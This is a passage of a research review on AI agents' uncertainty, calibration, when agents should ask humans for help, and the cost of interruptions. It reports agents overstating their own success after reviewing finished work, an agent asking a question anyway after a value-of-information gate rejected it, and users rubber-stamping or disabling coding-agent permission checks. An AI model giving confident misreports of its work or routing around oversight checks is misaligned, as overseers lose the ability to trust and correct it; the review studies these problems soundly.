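Uncertainty sampling beats random selection when the model answers everything, but it produces less than half as much value as random selection when errors are heavily penalized. Labelling near the threshold didn't always score highest. On a set of Wikipedia topics with k = 4, it scored 0.438 and random selection scored 0.530.

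Sayin and colleagues say the pattern stayed the same when they gave the classifier a stronger representation of the text, but their figures are more mixed. With batches of 30 and k = 2, uncertainty sampling now beat random selection on three of the four datasets, though at k = 8 it still never did. Whether uncertainty sampling fails therefore depends on the model and the stakes, and it is most likely to fail when the stakes are high.

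In this approach, both jobs use the same confidence score, but in different ways. The agent checks in when confidence falls below the threshold, and the developer buys labels for messages near it. Before buying any labels, the developer needs a rough idea of how harmful errors and how disruptive questions will be after release. As with entropy, the developer will also keep buying labels for a message that is near the threshold only because of noise.

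### From classifiers to language-model agents

The ideal scores and the theorem about abstention don't depend on images, so they also apply to an agent that makes one decision per message. They don't cover an agent whose earlier actions affect whether help can still work, for the reasons Zhang and colleagues found in their experiments.

The rankings of methods carry over much less well, even between two collections of photographs. On nine of the thirteen tasks that Mucsányi and colleagues tested, the order of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the order on ImageNet. All four groups of researchers worked with classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. None tested an agent that writes its own actions, or the stated confidence that such an agent often has to rely on. Oh and colleagues also suggested that any labelling score may have less room to improve a capable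 language model.

Repeated human labels also measure something different from the noise an agent faces. Ten clerks might all read "doesn't fit" as a refund request, making the message look free of noise, even though 40% of the shoppers who sent it wanted an exchange. To measure that noise, the shop would have to ask many shoppers who used the same words what they wanted.

A shop can compare any number of scores for check-ins using one set of messages with known answers. To compare them for label selection, it has to buy a separate set of labels for each score and retrain the agent on each set, preferably several times, because the differences between scores are often no larger than the variation between training runs. Most developers will therefore have much better evidence that a shared score works for check-ins than that it works for label selection.

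## How well calibrated agents are

Choosing training labels requires only a useful ranking by uncertainty. Deciding when an agent should check in usually also requires accurate probabilities, and a model can rank well without them.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly posed. For the other 87, the stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model settled 9, or 10.3%.

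The order of the probabilities was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems should clearly start with those. But a rule that calls in an expert whenever the chance of success is below half would never have called one, since every stated probability was 50% or more. Even where the model said 80% to 89%, it solved only 3 of 8. (With nine successes in all, and a list that the model picked itself, these figures are rough.)

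After choosing training labels, a developer retrains the model, often rewards it for outputs that people or automatic graders prefer, and then releases the agent, which receives messages that nobody selected. Each of these steps can change what an uncertainty score means.

### Checking the finished model

If a question costs $1 and a wrong return costs $20, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 95%. This cut-off is right only if the retrained agent is correct 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%. The developer can't check this using labels for the 500 messages the agent was least certain about, and needs a fresh random sample. If the agent has 95% confidence on 100 of those messages, its observed accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is enough to tell 95% from 88% but not from 93%.

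Another option is to fit a separate estimate to the finished model's errors. In *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate a fixed model's expected loss on each input, and suggest using this estimate both to choose training labels and to decide when to defer. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they compared training a new network to predict the losses directly with calculating the expected loss from a classifier's probabilities for each label.

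For a weak classifier with an average loss of 1.30, the best direct prediction of its loss was off by 1.09 on average. Estimates from the classifier's own probabilities were off by 0.96, and those from a much stronger network's probabilities by only 0.28, so using a second, better model may be the best way to tell when the first needs help. Recalibrating the stronger network's probabilities with Platt scaling raised the error to 1.71, which seems to conflict with the paper's claim that better calibration techniques help. Vasilyev and colleagues tested the estimate on deferral. It may not work as well for choosing labels, because Paplhám and colleagues had earlier found that choosing by a model's true expected error often did worse than choosing at random.

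### How rewards remove doubt

A language model first learns to predict text, usually under a cross-entropy penalty. If 60% of shoppers who write "doesn't fit" want a refund, the model minimises this penalty by giving "refund" a probability of 0.6. Now suppose the developer instead rewards the model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers "refund" with probability q, its expected reward is

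0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The trained agent always answers "refund", and its entropy on this message is zero, although four shoppers in ten still want an exchange. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the effect but doesn't remove the pressure.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops the theory behind the first half of this contrast. A model trained only to predict text should be calibrated over the meanings of its answers if it can predict the distribution of those answers from the question alone. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule it out.

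Language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before instruction tuning and RLHF, and less so afterwards, even when their accuracy improves, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* recounts. The best-known evidence for this is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Human preferences are part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding that reward models tend to favour confident answers, correct or not, and so teach the language model to sound sure. Post-training can also make confidence depend on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers varied more than the base version's when the same question was paraphrased.

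Training models with rewards for correct answers has a similar effect, even without human judges. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested several families of models on mathematics. Their calibration errors were above 0.3 before this training, which made the models even more overconfident.

This kind of training can even reverse a useful score. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on recordings of agents in three simulated environments. Before training, the average entropy of the model's words predicted which tasks would fail better than its stated confidence did. Training cut that entropy to about a sixth, and the AUROC for predicting failure from entropy fell to 0.40 in one environment and 0.43 in another, worse than guessing. Entropy now tended to be lower on the steps of failing tasks. A developer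 who used entropy to choose training labels and then to decide when the agent checks in would have had it check in on the wrong steps.

### Uncertainty in reward models

In RLHF, the uncertainty estimate used to select comparisons usually comes from the reward model, which developers don't normally ship with the agent. Using the same estimate to decide when the agent checks in would then mean moving it from the reward model to the agent. Even so, the estimate's quality matters for choosing labels.

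*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty about an answer's reward. Two are ensembles, one made of small networks on top of a frozen language model and one made of lightweight adapters that change the whole model. The third switches off random parts of a trained model and measures how much its output varies. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, fits a single layer on a frozen model and estimates the uncertainty in that layer's weights. Each method gives an interval for an answer's reward, and a prediction about which of two answers is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. The main score goes up for confident predictions that are right and down for confident ones that are wrong.

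No method was best in every setting. The choice and size of the starting model mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better with Skywork models, which other researchers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, than with general-purpose Qwen3 models. With Qwen3, they did worse than the methods that adjust the language model. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, so it may have underrated the frozen-model methods. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to their greater overconfidence.

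Calibration errors were below 0.1 for the predicted preferences and below 0.01 for the bounds, but uninformative predictions can also score well on both measures. The evaluation includes every comparison in both directions, so a model that always predicts 50% would have a calibration error of zero, and the smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%. The error for the bounds counts only bounds that are too tight, so an interval from 0 to 1 would also have an error of zero. The researchers didn't test whether lower calibration errors lead to better choices of labels.

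### Stated confidence in recent models

The best models now do well on some tests of stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, at 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

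Accuracy alone doesn't explain these scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, but stating 82.7% for every question would have earned it only 0.143. Its stated probabilities must therefore have tended to be lower for the answers it got wrong. The best models were also slightly underconfident on questions whose answers nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. An underconfident agent asks too often, which is usually safer than asking too rarely.

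Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives a score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low.

Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on telling real portraits from generated ones, and the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), where agents answered questions from evidence, the same model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. The model's Ultra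 version was overconfident by 51 points about Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the question-answering test when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material.

The portrait study shows improvement over time. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 points, while the leading models in July were nearly calibrated and better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and all of them were too optimistic. Overconfidence seemed to be falling across successive Claude models, but GPT and Llama models showed no trend.

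When an agent's confidence levels are wrong, they may also fail to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six frontier models the task in its title. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The models differed reliably in average confidence, so a stated confidence of 90% was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

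### Agents that predict their own success

An agent may take dozens of actions to complete a task, rather than giving a single answer to a question. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each task, a second copy of the agent's model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success at several stages. The last two columns give its estimates from reviewing the finished work, in one case by judging whether the work was correct and in the other by first looking for bugs.

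| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted on review | AUROC, before starting | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Predictions made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than predictions made with the finished code in view. The differences are too small to be certain with 100 tasks, but they go the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the model reviewing it. In one case, a model gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might get the exact name of a setting wrong. Given a tidy solution to review, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

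Claude's estimates during the work were no more useful. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. A rule that made the agent check in when its confidence dropped would have interrupted both kinds of task.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this only lowered the estimates overall, and Platt scaling of the ordinary review reduced the error much further, to 0.01. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates must stay close to 35%, so they are of little use for identifying which tasks need a person. Recalibration didn't improve Zhang and colleagues' interventions either. For Claude and Gemini, the search for bugs lowered estimates more on failed tasks than on successful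 ones, which suggests that it added information.

Smaller models are worse at predicting their own success. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three open-weight models to predict whether they would succeed on command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, the largest model, was overconfident by 13 points, and the two 9-billion-parameter models were overconfident by 22 and 38. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

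On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success beforehand and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but when it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. This matches Kaddour and colleagues' finding that seeing finished work can make a model's judgement worse.

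### Steps and whole tasks

An agent could be calibrated at every step and still give the wrong probability for the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with two steps that depend on the same coin flip. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the confidence at each step is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the task can never succeed.

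For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The possible error grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the product is 0.36, but the true chance that all succeed could be anything from 0 to 0.95. This assumes that no later step can repair a failed one, which is often untrue of agents.

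Real agents' errors are correlated across steps. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld's household tasks with a limit of 50 steps, and counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from the goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps, which treats them as independent, gives a 49% chance of getting that far without a wrong step, but 62% of runs did. Over all 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

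They therefore recommend asking the agent, at several points during the task, for the probability that the whole task will succeed. Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, pairs each checkpoint's estimate with the task's final outcome, then sorts the pairs into bins by estimate and averages the gaps, as in the ordinary calibration error.

Pooling the checkpoints can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent always reports 60% confidence that a return will succeed. Of 100 returns at the first step, 70 eventually succeed. Fifty are still unfinished at the fifth step, and 20 of those succeed. Across all 150 checkpoints, 90 outcomes are successes, or 60%, so the pooled error is zero. But the agent was 10 points too pessimistic at the first step and 20 points too optimistic at the fifth, when a check-in might have saved a failing return. Lin and colleagues recommend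 also reporting the average confidence minus the success rate at each step.

They did this for four models. HotpotQA runs had up to six steps and ALFWorld runs up to 50. In the table, a positive gap means overconfidence. The last column is the AUROC of a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken.

| Model and task | Pooled error | Gap early on | Gap near the end | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
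|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 | Better than step number | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

All four became more overconfident as the task went on, although Gemini's last figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. Gemini solved more of the HotpotQA questions than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated on them.

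Stated confidence clearly beat the step number only for Gemini. On ALFWorld the step number was a much better guide, because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the limit. Llama's confidence was misleading, since it was higher on average in the runs that failed. Hathidara found a similar pattern in recorded runs. In two of three environments, stated confidence ranked steps no better than the step number and output length did, even after training for calibration.

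Recalibration can make a poor uncertainty estimate look good. When Lin and colleagues refitted Llama's estimates to the outcomes, the pooled calibration error fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, because the refitted model gave the average success rate every time. For Qwen2.5-32B, refitting cut the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence near the end almost unchanged.

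Confidence in single actions did not help identify when an agent should ask for help. On ALFWorld, the first wrong step came about a third of the way into a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. Stated confidence in the action at that step was about 85% for both models, but only 10% of those Qwen runs and 8% of those Llama runs succeeded.

### When the inputs change

A shop's messages also change after release, for instance when it starts selling furniture. A deferral rule trained on old messages may fail in ways that a plain uncertainty score doesn't. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this on a clinical task with about 100,000 retinal photographs, 3% of which showed glaucoma. They compared two systems that learned to defer with five that defer when an uncertainty score is too high.

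The learned systems deferred poorly even on familiar images. If deferral works, accuracy on the remaining images should rise as the system defers more. For the learned systems, it rose only until they had deferred about 15% or 40% of cases, then fell. One of them had learned to defer images with glaucoma whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, that system deferred the ones it would have got right.

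Uncertainty scores did better overall, though not every one did. The best was SWAG, which treats the weights a network passes through late in training as a sample of plausible networks and measures how much their answers differ. A Bayesian network also held up under noise, but its scores were so small that a usable threshold would lie in the fourth or fifth decimal place. With Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method, accuracy fell as deferral increased, even on familiar images. On photographs from a camera that the training data didn't include, no model classified well enough for a meaningful comparison of deferral rules. The study covers one dataset and only two learned systems, so it shows only that uncertainty scores can be more robust.

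A system could also switch between the two kinds of rule. For example, the returns agent could follow a learned rule about which clerk handles which problem while messages look familiar, and fall back on a more cautious rule when epistemic uncertainty is high. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, built two systems that choose their deferral policy this way. In fraud detection, both outperformed the best existing methods and improved calibration. That is good evidence that switching can help, but a shop can't use it to estimate how many wrong returns switching would prevent.

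### Training for calibration

If rewards for right answers remove doubt, a different reward might restore it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (c − z)²

Suppose the agent answers "refund" to "doesn't fit" and is right 60% of the time. If it states 100% confidence, the expected penalty is 0.4 and the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 60%, the penalty falls to 0.24 and the reward rises to 0.36, the highest possible for this answer. The paper proves that the best policy under this reward is both accurate and calibrated. In its experiments, training with this reward improved calibration, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

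The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy. Wang and colleagues' model learned to move its confidence among a few high values, and they point out that a model can learn only from values it already tries. If the agent never states a confidence below 90%, it will settle on 90% for "doesn't fit", which earns a reward of 0.27, and never learn that 60% would earn more. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) traces the problem to having the model write its confidence as text. The paper's method instead reads a number from the model that training can adjust directly, and the paper reports that this gave the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared on mathematics and code. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps confidence in words but also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

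Hathidara adapted the idea to agents by scoring the agent's confidence at each step against the outcome of the whole task. The model attempts each task several times, and these attempts supply the outcomes. On live ALFWorld tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In tests on recorded runs from a simulated shop, the exact reward formula made little difference. Six rewards for accurate confidence gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training on the task alone.

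The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could predict this from the first step. It was much less able to distinguish failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. A signal like this can help an agent decide at the start whether to take a task or hand it off, but it's a poor guide to when to stop partway through.

Other researchers train models directly to abstain. *EARS* (2026) describes one such method, Abstain-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model both for declining an underspecified request and for asking a suitable follow-up question. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other, which differs by a single change such as a missing detail or a failed tool. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs,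 and 13 of the models did so in less than half. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

A developer may be able to improve this without retraining the model. In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised an agent's harness (the software and instructions around the model) in response to the agent's failures, while generating new tasks aimed at its weaknesses. On tasks it hadn't seen, the agent correctly declined 83.3% of the impossible ones, up from 61.7%. It also completed 76.7% of the possible ones, up from 68.3%, so it wasn't simply declining more often.

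## What a question costs the person asked

Even a perfectly calibrated agent can ask too often, because its probabilities don't measure how much a question bothers the person who answers it. The examples so far have mostly used a flat $1 per question. That suits annotators, who have set the time aside and work at a known price. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) paid professional annotators $30 an hour. At one label a minute, that comes to 50 cents a label, or $250 for 500 labels, and the annotators can work through them in any order. A principal is usually in the middle of something else when the agent's question arrives, and the developer doesn't pay for the interruption.

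### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar, ask the user first, or do nothing. Each option had one utility if the user wanted to schedule something and another if not, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility.

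| Option | User wants the calendar | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.38, ask when it is between 0.38 and 0.78, and open the calendar when it is higher. If the user is concentrating on something else, the utilities of asking may be lower, even though the email and the uncertainty about it are the same. If both utilities fall by 0.1, the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.67. If they fall by 0.2 instead, it should never ask.

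LookOut also adjusted when it offered help. Horvitz found that people liked to spend more time on long messages before accepting help, so the program waited longer to offer it when a message was long.

### Estimating what an interruption costs

LookOut's designers supplied default utilities, which users could change. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible instead tried to learn the cost of interrupting a particular person at a particular moment. People said how much they would pay to avoid an interruption, such as a phone call, when their cost of interruption was high, medium or low. A model estimated the probability of each level from the person's computer activity, calendar, camera and microphone. The expected cost is the average of the amounts people gave, weighted by those probabilities. If a call costs $10 at the high level, $2 at the medium level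 and nothing at the low level, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected cost is $5.60.

Two people each labelled five hours of video of themselves at work to train the models. The models identified the right level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing that person's most common level. When Horvitz and Apacible tested each person's model on the other person, accuracy fell to 32% and 28%, worse than guessing. A model trained on three people, including these two, reached 55% and 66%. Two test subjects are very few, but the results suggest that one person's tolerance shouldn't be used to predict another's. A shop would also know far less about what its shoppers were doing when it interrupted them.

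The harm is also difficult to measure. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly students, answered emails in the role of personnel manager at a medium-sized company. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with questions. The times below exclude the interruptions themselves, and the ratings run from 1 to 20.

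| Round | Minutes on the emails | Stress | Frustration | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 22.8 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Questions about the same subject | 20.3 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Questions about other subjects | 20.6 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The interrupted participants worked faster and made no more errors, but their emails were slightly shorter and they reported more stress, frustration and effort. A developer who measured only speed and errors would conclude that interruptions are harmless or even helpful. The participants' speed did not depend on whether the questions were related to the emails. By contrast, Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, reports that interruptions lengthened task times and had no effect on stress.

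### A cost for each question

Most evaluations of agents measure the user's burden by counting questions, if they measure it at all. Zhang and colleagues count each question as one unit and add two surcharges:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how worthwhile it is to ask, from 0 to 10. An AI judge gives both scores without seeing the reply. It gives a high v only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. "Refund or exchange?" might get r = 20 and v = 10, for a cost of 1. Asking a shopper to confirm their only order might get r = 16 and v = 2, for a cost of 2.

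To check the formula, two annotators read pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one. In 60 pairs with equal numbers of questions, they chose the conversation with the higher calculated cost in 75% of the answers that weren't ties. The value score alone matched their choices 74% of the time, while reading effort alone and the number of words in the questions each matched 57%. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do. However, the annotators were only reading transcripts and weren't interrupted during their own work.

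Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on customer service for a retailer, an airline and a phone company, and on shopping for a customer. The simulated users gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.8 questions per conversation, not counting those that company policy required, such as identity checks. The table shows the results when the researchers capped the number of optional questions.

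| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes the limits look better than they are. An agent that never asked would still earn about 35 of the 49 points that unrestricted agents earned, so agents limited to one question missed half of the points that asking could add. The three reductions in the burden on the person asked also shrink, to 38%, 27% and 17%, if compulsory questions are also counted, at one unit each.

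The questions that a three-question limit prevented would have raised reward by 1.8 points, on a scale of 100, per unit of the user's attention. The limit is therefore worthwhile for a user who would give up more than that to avoid spending one unit. In a separate test on research questions, where the user held many clues and revealed them one at a time, limits of one to eight questions reduced the attention required by only 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points.

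The best limit on questions also depends on the model. In the phone company's tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted three points for each unit of attention, the three models that gained most per unit did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one.

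A limit doesn't help an agent choose which questions to ask, so Zhang and colleagues had the model check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said and what the agent had found. This cut attention cost by another 13% with little loss of reward. The check removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike.

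Reducing the number of questions can also hide the fact that an agent asks too few. In the shopping tasks, even unrestricted agents learned only 31% of the shopper's hidden requirements. The check sometimes made this worse by treating the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. For example, an agent can't learn the shopper's waist size from a list of available sizes.

### Why a value-of-information gate saved nothing

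A rule that lets an agent ask only when the answer is worth more than the interruption should reduce the burden on users. Zhang and colleagues tested such a rule, adapted from Dong and colleagues' algorithm. On a rescaled version of their attention cost, agents using the rule scored 30.7 and agents that asked freely scored 29.5. The rule also lowered reward from 49.4 to 47.4.

Part of the explanation is that the gate rarely blocked a question. It allowed any question whose answer was expected to raise the probability of the agent's best guess about the user's needs by more than 0.27. That threshold came from a scale of what users might give up to save attention, which has different units. 82% of the estimates exceeded it. Requests for confirmation bypassed the gate. In customer service, if the gate rejected a question and two revisions of it, the agent asked anyway.

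Zhang and colleagues fixed these faults in a follow-up with three GPT models. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.65 reduced the number of questions per conversation from 3.4 to 1.7 and 0.4, respectively. But the agents earned 4.2 and 3.0 points less reward than agents that had a simple limit on questions and took up the same amount of the user's attention. When agents used the gate together with a limit of one to three questions, they asked as many questions as agents with the limit alone, but the questions were judged 8.8 points less valuable on a 100-point scale. Their reward was also 4.6 points lower for the same amount of attention.

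The more basic problem was therefore the estimates. Among the questions the original gate approved, the estimated value did not correlate with the judge's score. The gate measured how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about what the user meant, not how much it would improve the result, and the model had to invent the possible meanings, their probabilities and the user's replies. The value-of-information rule needs accurate estimates, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does show that a crude limit can work better when the estimates are poor.

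### Answers that come too late

An annotator's label is usually just as useful a week later, but a principal's answer can lose value within minutes as the agent builds more work on its guess. Gulati and colleagues isolated this effect by controlling when the answer arrived. They took 84 tasks with some information removed, disabled the agent's ability to ask, and inserted the missing information as a message from the user. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with full instructions. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs across four models.

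As described earlier, an answer about the goal was almost worthless by the halfway point of short tasks with software tools. Late answers were more useful in software repair. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| What was missing | No answer | Answer at 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| A rule or limit | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
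| Which data or files to use | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Every late answer in these figures did better than no answer, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. The best support for their conclusion comes from the short tasks, where learning which data to use 90% of the way through gave a success rate of 0.25, compared with 0.33 without help. Each figure in the table is based on only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

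Late answers also waste work even when the task succeeds. In simulated office tasks, when the agent got an answer 90% of the way through, 22% of its earlier actions did not appear in the run where it had full information from the start. The figure was 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through. Some of the extra actions were useful exploration, so 22% overstates the waste.

When the agents in those office tasks could choose when to ask, they tended to ask late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in 100 sessions, although it had instructions to ask and a warning that critical information might be missing. All three models are now several generations old.

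The moment when asking would most help the task may be a bad time to interrupt the principal. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) studies one compromise, bounded deferral, in which a system holds a message for a limited time in case a less disruptive moment comes.

Suppose an office agent has a question whose answer is worth $8 now. The principal is in a meeting, so asking now costs $5, while asking in half an hour would cost $1. Asking now gains $3. If the agent keeps working and a share C of its actions by then depend on a guess, the answer will be worth at most $8 × (1 − C), by Gulati and colleagues' bound. If C is more than one half, waiting gains less than $3, so the agent should interrupt the meeting. It could also spend the half-hour on work it has to do regardless of the answer.

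### Approving without reading

So far, this report has assumed that the principal gives every question the same attention. Coding agents test that assumption on a large scale, because they often ask for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

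Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test their attention, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to justify asking its users less often. Still, most testers didn't refuse the command even early in a session, so repetition isn't the only problem.

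A needless prompt takes a few seconds and also habituates the principal, who then catches fewer dangerous commands. Suppose 1 command in 100 is dangerous and would do $1,000 of damage, and the principal catches 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but 5% later. A prompt then prevents $1.70 of damage on average early on and 50 cents later. If each prompt takes $1 worth of time and attention, only the early ones are worthwhile. If the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by about 0.24 percentage points for all the prompts that follow. With 20 still to come, that adds 48 cents of expected damage, which a fixed penalty per question leaves out.

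Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If an agent asks too often, users may turn the checks off, and the agent then can't ask when it matters.

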